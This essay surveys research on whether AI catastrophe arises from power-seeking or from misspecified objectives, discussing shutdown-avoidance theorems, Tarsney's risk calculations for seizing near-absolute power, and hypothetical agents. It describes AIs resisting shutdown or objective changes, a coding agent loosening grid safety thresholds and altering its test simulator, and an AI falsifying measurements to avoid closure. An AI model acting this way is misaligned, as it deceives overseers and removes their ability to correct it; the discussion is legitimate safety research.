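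In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that the agent learns a goal, and considered every goal that training leaves possible, meaning every reward function under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin always lies at the end of the level during training, so the same behaviour is optimal for "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

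In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the agent arrives in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. No state it could reach from there appeared in training, so training doesn't constrain those states' rewards. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once, but it could return to certain other states repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal, swapping its reward with that of one of these recurring states makes it better for the agent to avoid shutdown and collect the higher reward repeatedly. With $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour avoiding it. Of the goals that favour one or the other, at least $n/(n+1)$ therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states. More states qualify as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

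Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this figure and call for research on how likely they are to hold. One is that no reward is negative. If the agent received a negative reward for each step it stayed on, many more goals would favour switching off. The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit the agent's training. A randomly chosen goal could assign any value to unfamiliar states, however much they resembled familiar ones. The CoinRun agent behaved more systematically, carrying a simple habit from the old levels into the new ones. Whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown then depends on the habits it has learned, which can't be determined by counting the goals that fit its training.

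### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Some philosophers doubt that the counting predicts anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which is worth 1 to him, and robbing her, which is worth −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. This doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values weren't assigned at random. He argues that an AI's values wouldn't be either, if it could learn values reasonably well and its training was reasonably good.

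Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function. They added that it may be hard to write one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the theorems describe what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goal, and anything we learn about its goal can change that expectation.

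Thorstad also argues that the danger would be easy to remove if the number of states determined what AIs do. Suppose the designers of the robot at the junction replace its single off state with 97 inescapable rooms, in each of which it harmlessly counts sheep. Thorstad calls such a place Dreamland. Of the robot's 100 final locations, 97 now lie to the left, so turning left is optimal for 97% of reward functions. If real AIs behaved like this, designers could keep them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If real AIs didn't behave like this, because the sheep-counting rooms would all be much the same to them, then it can't matter much that being off is only one state.

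The second possibility seems far more likely, but it damages the theorems more than it damages the older, informal argument. In that argument, a paperclip-making AI would avoid being switched off because it makes no paperclips while it is off, and it would stay out of Dreamland for the same reason. The argument doesn't rely on counting states, but it does require knowing that the AI wants something in the outside world, which is a substantive claim about its goal.

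An agent that values power won't necessarily pursue it very far. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The usual argument about AI takeover requires that AIs be likely to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues argue mainly that AIs would resist shutdown, which explains why a dangerous AI would be hard to stop but not why it would be dangerous in the first place.

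Thorstad expects training to make AIs better than this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this to find a cure, and it refused on moral grounds. One answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of how a system would act, but it suggests that a language model needn't interpret a goal as crudely as the AI in Russell's story.

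J. Dmitri Gallow is another sceptic. According to Thorstad, Gallow found in "Instrumental Divergence" that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but that disempowering humans might close some of them, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow adds that an agent that tends to preserve its options need not tend to make them as secure as possible. The robot, for instance, might prefer the hall to being off but have no reason to disarm everyone who could one day lock the workshops.

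Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Gallow's negative results also assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, so his doubts share a weakness with the theorems. Human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain real systems' goals, which may favour power more or less than random ones do. Bales and colleagues advise both sides to say more about which goals future AIs are likely to have.

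### A more modest claim about power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responded to Gallow and to a 2024 paper by Thorstad with a qualified defence. He dropped the stream of discounted rewards and modelled an agent that makes a series of choices, some subject to chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent has certain lotteries available, each of which gives a probability to every outcome. He assumed that we know almost nothing about the agent's goal: no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no way of valuing the outcomes is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

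In the simplest of Tarsney's four definitions, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. He proved that an agent with an unknown goal is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Under a stricter definition, for every lottery the weaker position allows, the stronger one must let the agent shift a little more probability towards any outcome it chooses. The agent is then certain, or almost certain, to choose the stronger position. Money, energy and computing power come close to satisfying this stricter definition because they help with nearly anything.

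This result is closer to what the conjecture needs than the counting theorems are. An agent whose chances improve for every outcome gains from the extra power itself, whichever outcome it prefers, unlike the robot that wanted the middle workshop and gained nothing from the other two. Such an agent would accept some sacrifice or risk to get that power. Gallow had warned that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks, it is trivially worth having. Tarsney replied that his results are simple but still informative, because they cover survival and gathering information and imply that agents will take risks for power. He conceded that real choices seldom fit his definitions exactly, since nearly every choice closes some possibilities while opening others.

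When options do conflict, it may be impossible to rank them by power. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes from one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the second, it can choose one outcome and raise its chance to 3/12, while each of the others has a chance of 1/12. An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected value of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Which position is more useful therefore depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney used this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

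The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. No agent can expect to do better than that, whatever its goal. How much risk it would accept depends on how well it could do without such power. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that near-absolute power is worth 0.95 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If staying within its limits is worth 0.5, an attempt is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about 53%. If staying within its limits is worth 0.9, the chance must exceed about 95%. An AI whose goal can be largely satisfied under human control is therefore much less inclined to try.

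Tarsney expects the argument to predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. It predicts most about a superhuman AI with a real chance of taking over, the kind of AI Turner's conjecture is about. Tarsney set aside agents that dislike seeking power in itself, and he made no claim about how hard it is to give an AI good values.

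### When one agent's power costs another

None of these results involves anyone besides the agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they offer this as an extrapolation from their theorems. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Thorstad remarks that an agent could equally well put itself in a strong position in order to help humanity or save the whales.

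Tarsney also leaves the question open, and gives an example in which power is not rivalrous at all. Some friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. He thinks power must become at least partly rivalrous when agents, like Ogre and Giant, want different things and refuse to give way.

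The example of the robot at the junction shows how much these details matter. Suppose a person also uses the three workshops and has goals independent of the robot's, so that the person's power, measured in the same way, is 3/4. If the two can share a workshop, the robot's arrival doesn't reduce the person's power. If the robot keeps the person out of the workshop it uses, the person has two left to choose from, and their power falls to 2/3. If the robot's furnace fills the whole building with poisonous smoke, the person can't use any of them. In all three versions the robot's own POWER in the hall is 3/4, and the theorem applies to it in the same way. The versions differ in how much damage the robot does, and the smoke in the last one does nothing to increase the robot's power.

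An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much "most reward functions" can differ from the ones people write. They suggest that an agent crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase at once, because breaking it reduces the options available later. Yet a designer could easily write a function that rewards only reaching the far side, which would lead the agent to break the vase. That function is unusual, because most of its rearrangements would make the vase's condition matter somewhere. If we used what holds for most reward functions to predict how agents will behave, we would expect few broken vases.

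The theorems make it reasonable to guess that a far-sighted agent whose goal we know little about will find it useful to stay on and keep its options open. That supports one step in reading (a) of the conjecture, on which most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. On reading (b), whenever a goal that isn't evil has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is the reason. The theorems can't establish this, because their models contain no people for a catastrophe to happen to. They would still be true if powerful agents never hurt anyone, or if most of the damage came from agents that gained nothing by it. Krakovna, whose contrary intuitions about the conjecture Turner had recorded, could prove that many trained agents would avoid shutdown without changing her mind about what makes an AI dangerous. A proof about harm has to include the things people value, as the theorems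 on misspecified objectives do.

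## The opposing view that a wrong objective is enough

Some researchers think a capable AI can ruin what people value just by pursuing an objective that leaves something out. The more resources it uses for what the objective includes, the fewer remain for everything else, and it has no reason to stop while any remain. In the theorems that support this view, the AI does harm without gathering power as a separate step.

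### Ten units of land

Suppose a town divides ten units of land between farms and parks. With $a$ units of farmland and $b$ units of parkland, the land is worth $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ to the residents, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. An even split is worth $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. The town then puts an AI in charge of the land and rewards it only for farmland. The AI turns all ten units into farms, and the value falls to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

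The loss stops there because $\sqrt{b}$ cannot fall below zero. If the land were worth $\ln a + \ln b$ instead, the loss would have no limit. An even split would be worth about 3.22, but the total would be roughly zero with only a tenth of a unit of parkland and −11.5 with only a millionth. Logarithms suit things that people can't do without, such as drinking water.

The AI may do good at first. If the town begins with one unit of farmland and nine of parks, the land is worth 4. Converting four units of parks to farmland raises the value to 4.47, converting four more brings it back to 4, and converting the last one lowers it to 3.16. The AI's score rises the whole time, so someone who checked early would think the objective was good.

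*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens in a much wider class of cases. Its model has a human, a robot and a world with several attributes. More of any attribute is better for the human, but physical limits stop the robot from raising all of them at once. The robot's proxy objective rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

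Whether the result is a disaster depends on how bad the trade becomes as it continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition would fail if the land were worth $a + b$, because the total would be 10 however the AI divided it. Where the condition holds, the human can lose any amount of value if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The loss is limited in the square-root example, because even having no parks lowers the land's value to residents by a finite amount. If the square roots were replaced with logarithms, the value would fall without limit as parkland approached zero.

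One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward it only for revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. An equal balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises the sum of the two rewarded attributes and lets the others fall to zero, each rewarded attribute reaches about 7.1 and the total drops to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and the human eventually ended up worse off each time.

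Two remedies work in the model. The first is to make the robot leave every ignored attribute as it was, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the town, the AI could then farm unused land but not plough up a park. This is hard in practice because the designer would have to protect many things without knowing what they are.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each step, the human rewards the robot for the attributes that matter most at that point, relative to what they use up. The town would reward farmland until there were five units of it and then stop. For this to work, the robot must not change the world faster than the human can react, hinder the human from changing its objective, or be wasteful. A wasteful robot might destroy a whole park to gain a square metre of farmland, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately.

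### Two baselines for catastrophe

The town's mistake is easy to see because the example has only two attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell an AI to make its objective safe when nobody can list everything that matters. They studied "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. The alternative is to score the AI's actions, for instance by how closely they match what a person would do. Designers like to score outcomes because they can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but this also leaves the AI free to choose methods that nobody would have accepted.

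In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, so harm that people later repair may do little to lower its score. The AI knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They define catastrophe by comparing the true reward that policy earns with two baselines.

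One baseline, the contemporary value, is the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. It would be useless, but people would be about as well off as before anyone built it.

The other baseline, the primordial value, is the value people can expect when an AI that understands its environment maximises a reward function containing no information about what they want. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximise the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into numbers. The highest-scoring images may look nothing like the present world, and the robot would rearrange the world to produce them. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but this one is far more dangerous because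 it can bring about what its objective rewards.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold set somewhere between these baselines, whereas Turner defines it in terms of people losing the ability to get what they want. Under the Marklund definition, a takeover counts as a catastrophe only if the world that follows is bad enough, and so does anything else that leads to an equally bad world.

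### The information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues' simplest example has an endless list of outcomes, each either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and only one in a million is attainable in the AI's actual environment. The AI knows which are attainable, but the designer has to write the objective without knowing. They also assume that a policy picked at random is more likely to be safe than an outcome picked at random. If 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, the contemporary value is 0.9 and the primordial value is 0.01. A safety threshold of 0.5 lies between them.

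To see why a safe objective needs so much information, imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million bins, of which only one will turn out to be attainable. The AI will aim for whichever outcome in that bin the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which bin it will be, so for the AI to end up safe half of the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the bins. With no information, the top outcome in a bin is safe 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 50% takes at least

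$$0.5\,\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\,\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

for each bin, or about 2.33 million bits for all of them.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to environments in which an agent can't be sure of the outcome of its policy. If the AI's expected performance reaches the safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

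The left-hand side is the amount of information the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. A designer who sends the AI a message of fixed length must use at least this many bits. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The baseline term $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward it is based on. $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one coin differs from another. If the designer supplies less information than the right-hand side, the AI's expected performance is catastrophic.

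With a baseline term of 0.01, a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is again 2.33 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. If the designer taught the AI by answering yes-or-no questions, each answer would carry at most one bit, so the designer would need to give at least 2.3 million answers, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

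The bound rises quickly as outcomes become harder to attain, reaching 2.3 billion bits at one in a billion. It is much less sensitive to the baseline term. Cutting that term from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the original figure only to 5.6 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for real tasks. Their example is a coding agent that writes and runs a company's software. A full description of one possible future, with every request, log and piece of data, might take terabytes, and the designer might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of futures. But their bound depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe future, which is much less than a full description if safe futures are common. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives a terabyte for each future only if the baseline term is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The claim that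 a safe objective is out of reach therefore depends on safe futures being extraordinarily rare, any particular future being very hard to attain, or both.

### How far one judgement reaches

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But real designers can specify the value of countless futures at once with an instruction such as "avoid blackouts".

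Marklund and colleagues try to allow for this by sorting outcomes into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same value, but knowing one group's value doesn't help predict another's. The same bound then applies, using the attainability of a group instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar futures tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a group may be no easier to reach than one of its members.

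That is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. "The lights stay on" covers so many futures that a capable AI could almost always reach one of them. If groups were that broad, attainability would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would shrink from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. But the futures in such a broad group aren't equally good. The lights may stay on because the AI repairs the power lines or because it disables the safety equipment, and each such difference splits the group into narrower ones. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how finely human values divide up futures. Turner's view that people can make a good future in many different ways suggests that safe groups are broad. Marklund and colleagues admit that their version of generalisation is extreme and leave other versions to future work.

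They also assume that the designer's values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. People have built hospitals, roads and power lines to make the things they value easier to attain, so good futures are probably more attainable than this assumption implies.

A further assumption is that the designer fixes the objective once, before the AI learns about its environment. This makes the number so large in the example with the bins, because the designer has to prepare for a million possibilities, only one of which will arise. If the AI could find out which bin was attainable and ask the designer about it, 2.33 bits might be enough. Marklund and colleagues agree that continually updating the objective should help. The designer could react to what the AI does, and the AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave open when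 this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

They also note that developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further training. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise any objective while in use, although it may behave as if it did. Their theorem and Turner's conjecture share this limitation because both concern optimal policies.

### Why a weaker agent can do better

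In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from competence. An AI that perfectly maximises a poor proxy is catastrophic, while one that acts at random isn't, though it does no better than the contemporary value. They show that an AI of intermediate competence can do better than either.

In this part of the model, the AI starts from a mixture of the best blind policies, which contain no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. It can shift towards policies with more proxy reward, but it is penalized for moving away from that mixture. A single number sets how strongly it optimizes the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some optimization strength will make the AI do better than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

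The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. When the AI shifts slightly towards the policies this proxy favours, the noise cancels out on average, but the copy of the true reward doesn't. The result requires only that some blind policies are sometimes better than others.

The town's AI, for example, starts with one unit of farmland. It helps the residents if it can convert only four units and harms them if it can convert all nine. A designer can't tell from the theorem how large the gain will be or where to stop. Developers already limit their systems in similar ways, by keeping a trained language model close to its original version or by ending training early. Such limits also restrict the good an AI can do, and one kept close to what people already know how to do is unlikely to find a cure for cancer.

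A limit on capability would also make sense if Turner were right, because a weaker AI is less able to take control from people. We therefore can't use Goldilocks' Law to determine whether catastrophe comes from seeking power or from the wrong objective alone.

### Whether taking resources is seeking power

Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Marklund and colleagues set out to test Turner's conjecture. Marklund and colleagues mention power-seeking only when they list related work. The arguments on both sides of this dispute are therefore mostly inferences from these researchers' models, not claims they made about the conjecture.

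A defender of the conjecture could reply that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out power-seeking only because it starts with the AI already in full control. In the model, the human can change things only through the robot. A real AI would first have to get control of the town's land. Residents would object long before it ploughed up the last park, and it would have to overcome their resistance.

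Rohin Shah's *Summary for the Alignment Newsletter* gives some support to this reply. Shah wrote that if a goal benefits from more resources, seizing them from another agent helps the agent that takes them and hurts the one that loses them. Turning parks into farms looks like a seizure of this kind.

But acquiring land and using it up affect an AI's power differently. An AI that holds ten units of unused land could use them for many different goals. Turning them all into farms reduces its power if the change is irreversible and leaves its power the same if the change is reversible. The residents lose their parks because of this conversion, which doesn't make the AI more powerful in either case. The AI would also want the land if the land were useful only for farming, so by the removal test it need not be seeking power even when it takes the land.

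*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related case in which the means to a goal become the goal. Suppose that reaching the final goal earns a reward of 100, but the agent must then spend a thousand steps earning nothing, for an average of about 0.1 per step. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives 5 for each step the agent spends at a stepping stone on the way. The agent will stay at the stepping stone forever. If the stepping stone is money, the agent will hoard it and never buy what the money was for. The hoard may make the agent very powerful, but the agent isn't seeking power as a means to anything else, so Turner's definition of power-seeking doesn't cover it.

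The coding agent is a better example for critics of the conjecture. Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company using one to maintain the software that manages an energy grid. The company rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. With much less protection, the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

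The agent apparently needs no new access to do any of this, because changing the grid's software is its job. It doesn't acquire money or computing power or need to overcome anyone's resistance. If the reward counts every outage equally, a perfectly informed agent might foresee the nationwide blackout and accept it, because one outage scores better than fifty brief shutdowns. This policy would be optimal and do great damage without giving the agent any more power.

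A defender of the conjecture could argue that an agent that corrupts the simulator's tests weakens the company's control over it, since the tests are one way the company checks on the agent. Whether this counts as power-seeking depends on the agent's reason. If the agent alters the simulator because its reward includes the test results, it would do so even if nobody acted on them. If it does so because the company would replace it after a failed test, it is protecting its own power. An agent could have both reasons, but Marklund and colleagues give only the first in their example.

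The defender could also argue that people could recover, since the company could restore the thresholds and replace the agent unless it resisted. This argument is much stronger for the robot that rearranges the world to match an untrained network, because people would certainly try to stop it and it could hardly succeed without overpowering them. Theorem 1 doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because an outcome is attainable if any policy leads to it, whether that policy makes a few edits to a file or begins by conquering the planet.

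The theorem therefore supports one half of Turner's conjecture, that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies, but not his explanation for it. If most of these policies involve taking control, the theorem and the conjecture are both right. The theorem conflicts with reading (b) of the conjecture only if some of the catastrophes need no power. Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can correct any particular failure, such as the loosened thresholds, after noticing it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

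The two views are also closest on the question of correction. Changing the objective as the AI works is a remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and the most promising one that Marklund and colleagues suggest. But an AI with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent the change. The town's AI would lose half of its possible farmland if the council stopped rewarding it at five units, so it would gain by preventing that. Doing so would be power-seeking in Turner's sense. A wrong objective might then be enough to start the harm, and power-seeking would keep people from ending it.

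### Krakovna's doubts

Victoria Krakovna told Turner, in a discussion of his proposal to penalise gains in power, that she wasn't convinced the conjecture was true or that power-seeking would be the main way superintelligent systems affected the world. People already worry about pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, none of which requires anyone to take over the world. Her intuition was that the world is fragile enough for a superintelligent AI to set off such a disaster relatively easily without taking over.

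Her example was an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally let one escape, the pandemic could kill most or all life on the planet, even though the AI had not sought power. Since she described the escape as an accident, a defender can answer that the conjecture covers only optimal policies. But this answer no longer works if sealing the laboratory slows the work down and the AI's reward counts only new viruses, because the optimal policy may then be to leave the laboratory unsealed.

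Krakovna offered the example in reply to Turner, who had suggested that a sufficiently smart system might realise that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and so avoid breaking them while people had power over it. On this account, it would start causing serious side effects only after it had escaped human control. By the same reasoning, the virus-making AI would keep its laboratory sealed because it expected someone to shut it down if the virus got out.

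This works only if the AI has something to lose and people can still respond. An AI that had already collected all its reward would have no reason to hold back, and a pandemic might leave nobody able to switch the AI off.

Krakovna and Turner also disagreed about SafeLife, a set of game-like environments in which researchers test whether an agent avoids side effects. The levels contain patterns of living cells in different colours. Krakovna supposed that she cared only about the green patterns and that the agent destroyed them all. If she couldn't create new ones, she would lose her ability to get what she wanted, even though the agent had not sought power. That would be a catastrophe in Turner's sense. Turner answered that SafeLife falls outside the scope he had set for the conjecture, because gaining power over other agents isn't a concern there.

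The limit protects the conjecture from this counterexample but doesn't remove the worry behind it. The real world also contains things that people depend on and can't recreate, such as a stable climate. An AI could destroy them without competing with anyone for power if its objective gave them no weight and people couldn't stop it in time.

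## Proposed catastrophes in which the agent seeks no power

Krakovna's virus-making AI is one of several imagined systems that do terrible harm without trying to gain power. The disputed claim is that the AI acts in order to raise its own power. Victims lose power in every catastrophe, whether the cause is a takeover, an asteroid or a leaking pipe, because Turner defines catastrophe as a loss of ability. If "catastrophe works through power" meant only that victims lose power, no case could count against it.

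A defender of the conjecture might reply that an AI that ruins everyone else gains power over them. Suppose an AI runs 10 of a country's 100 power stations and destroys the other 90. Its share of the country's electricity rises from a tenth to all of it, although it generates no more than before. It has gained power in Turner's sense only if it can now achieve more goals, for example because the owners of the other stations had been keeping it from building where it liked. Even then, it was seeking power only if it destroyed the stations for the sake of that gain.

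### How to tell whether power was the reason

Under the removal test, an AI was seeking power if it would drop the harmful policy once its actions no longer affected its resources, abilities or protection from interference, with everything else unchanged. Suppose seizing an electricity grid is worth 1 to an AI because it directly helps with its task, plus 5 for the power it brings, minus 2 for the effort and risk. The AI gains 4 by seizing the grid. If it would have the same power either way, it would lose 1 by seizing the grid, so it would leave the grid alone.

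If the direct help were worth 3 instead of 1, the AI would gain 1 by seizing the grid even if the power were worth nothing to it. It would have two reasons to seize the grid, either of which would be enough. Such an AI does seek power, but removing that motive would not stop it from seizing the grid, just as oxygen would not save Collman's travellers on the moon.

A harmful policy that the AI would choose even if it gained no power is a counterexample to the conjecture only if it meets three other conditions. The policy must be optimal for the AI's goal, since the conjecture doesn't cover mistakes. People must be unable to notice the harm and recover from it. And the case can't be one that Turner excluded, such as evil goals or structural risk.

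The conjecture's best defence is that people could more easily recover from the harm done by an AI that doesn't seek power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a power-seeking AI with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread and can't outwit the people containing it. He thinks an AI that doesn't seek power could do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it wouldn't try to keep that power when people came to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

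Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, because they replicate themselves, though they lack the AI's intelligence. This matters for Krakovna's laboratory example, where the AI might let people switch it off at once but the virus would keep spreading. Carlsmith's argument is also weaker where the AI already has great power.

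### Cruelty and idleness

Turner made an exception for evil goals because an AI that values human suffering would hurt people even if it gained no power by doing so. But such an AI could cause a catastrophe without seeking power only if it already had the means to do the damage. Suppose it runs on one computer in a locked office, where all it can do is insult whoever logs in. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to escape, gather resources and keep people from switching it off, all as a means to cruelty.

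A developer could accidentally create a cruel AI by putting a minus sign in front of a reward function that rewards human welfare, so that it rewards the absence of welfare instead. But most goals have nothing to do with human welfare. Brennan-Marquez, in a proposal on the funding site Manifund, argues that a "sadistic" AI is so terrifying that guarding against it may be worth enormous sacrifices at any probability above zero. That may be a good reason to take precautions, but the conjecture is about what unaligned goals tend to lead to, so a rare exception, however terrible, does little to weaken it.

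A reader of Turner's post imagined an asteroid-defence system that is given a new goal of doing nothing at a critical moment. Doing nothing would achieve that goal without gaining the AI any power. If the asteroid were a day away, nobody could make up for the AI's inaction in time.

Whether the AI's policy of doing nothing causes this catastrophe depends on what we compare it with. The policy leads to deaths that a working defence system would have prevented, but it changes nothing compared with a world in which nobody built the system. The reader called replacing the goal the catastrophic act, and on that view the fault lies with whoever replaced it.

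If omissions do count, the problem extends beyond asteroids. A city might leave its water treatment to an AI and dismiss the engineers who used to do the work. Any goal that led the AI to stop treating the water would then endanger the city. The more people depend on AI for things they can no longer do themselves, the more often an AI could cause a disaster just by doing nothing.

### A blackout that starts a war

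Turner gave the example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and so triggers a nuclear war, and answered that the conjecture concerns what makes a policy optimal. Suppose the AI's goal is to keep the supply steady, but it misreads a fault and cuts power to a radar station, and the officers there mistake the blackout for an attack. Reading the fault correctly would have served the AI's goal better, so its policy wasn't optimal and Turner's answer is a good one.

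The reply is weaker if the AI foresees the risk of war and accepts it. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each year of normal running, or 1.01 if it saves money by neglecting the line to the radar station. Each year of neglect brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that destroys the grid and permanently ends the AI's reward. Maintaining the line is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and neglecting it is worth $1.01/(1-0.999\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, these come to 10 and about 10.01, so the optimal policy is to risk the war. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, they come to 100 and about 91.9, so the AI maintains the line. The switch happens at a $\gamma$ of about 0.91.

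The AI that takes the risk gains no power from it, so by the removal test it isn't seeking power. But Turner defined alignment in terms of policies that stay optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future, and taking this risk is not such a policy. A defender of the conjecture can therefore exclude the short-sighted AI. A far-sighted AI avoids the war because it needs the grid. Its interest in keeping its own abilities, the same motive that set Ogre against Giant, here protects the people who would die in the war. A more serious counterexample needs an AI that has no use for what it destroys.

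### Poison that harms only people

An AI that runs a chemical works needs electricity and raw materials, but it doesn't need air that people can breathe. Suppose its process releases a gas that is harmless to machines but slowly destroys human lungs, with no symptoms until the damage is permanent. The gas spreads around the world. A filter would catch it but reduce output by about 1%. Over the lifetime of the works, the AI receives a total reward of 100 with the filter and 101 without it. If people discover the gas in time, they close the works, and the AI receives only 50.

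If $q$ is the chance of discovery, leaving out the filter is worth $101 - 51q$, which is more than 100 whenever $q$ is below 1/51, or about 2%. The AI then releases the gas, even if it has no prospect of gaining power. None of Turner's exclusions covers this case, because the AI isn't cruel or mistaken about its own goal, nobody can repair the harm, and the case involves a single AI in the real world.

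If people watch more closely, so that the chance of discovery is above 2%, the AI does better to install the filter, unless it can falsify the air measurements or make the works impossible to close. If it did either in order to keep running, it would be seeking power. Vigilance doesn't prevent harm that nobody is looking for, but it does prevent some of these catastrophes and make others depend on power-seeking. That is a good reason to expect a link between catastrophe and power wherever people are alert.

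Published versions of this case usually involve many companies instead of one factory. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Because these companies don't depend on people to make or buy their goods, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being and eventually become harmful.

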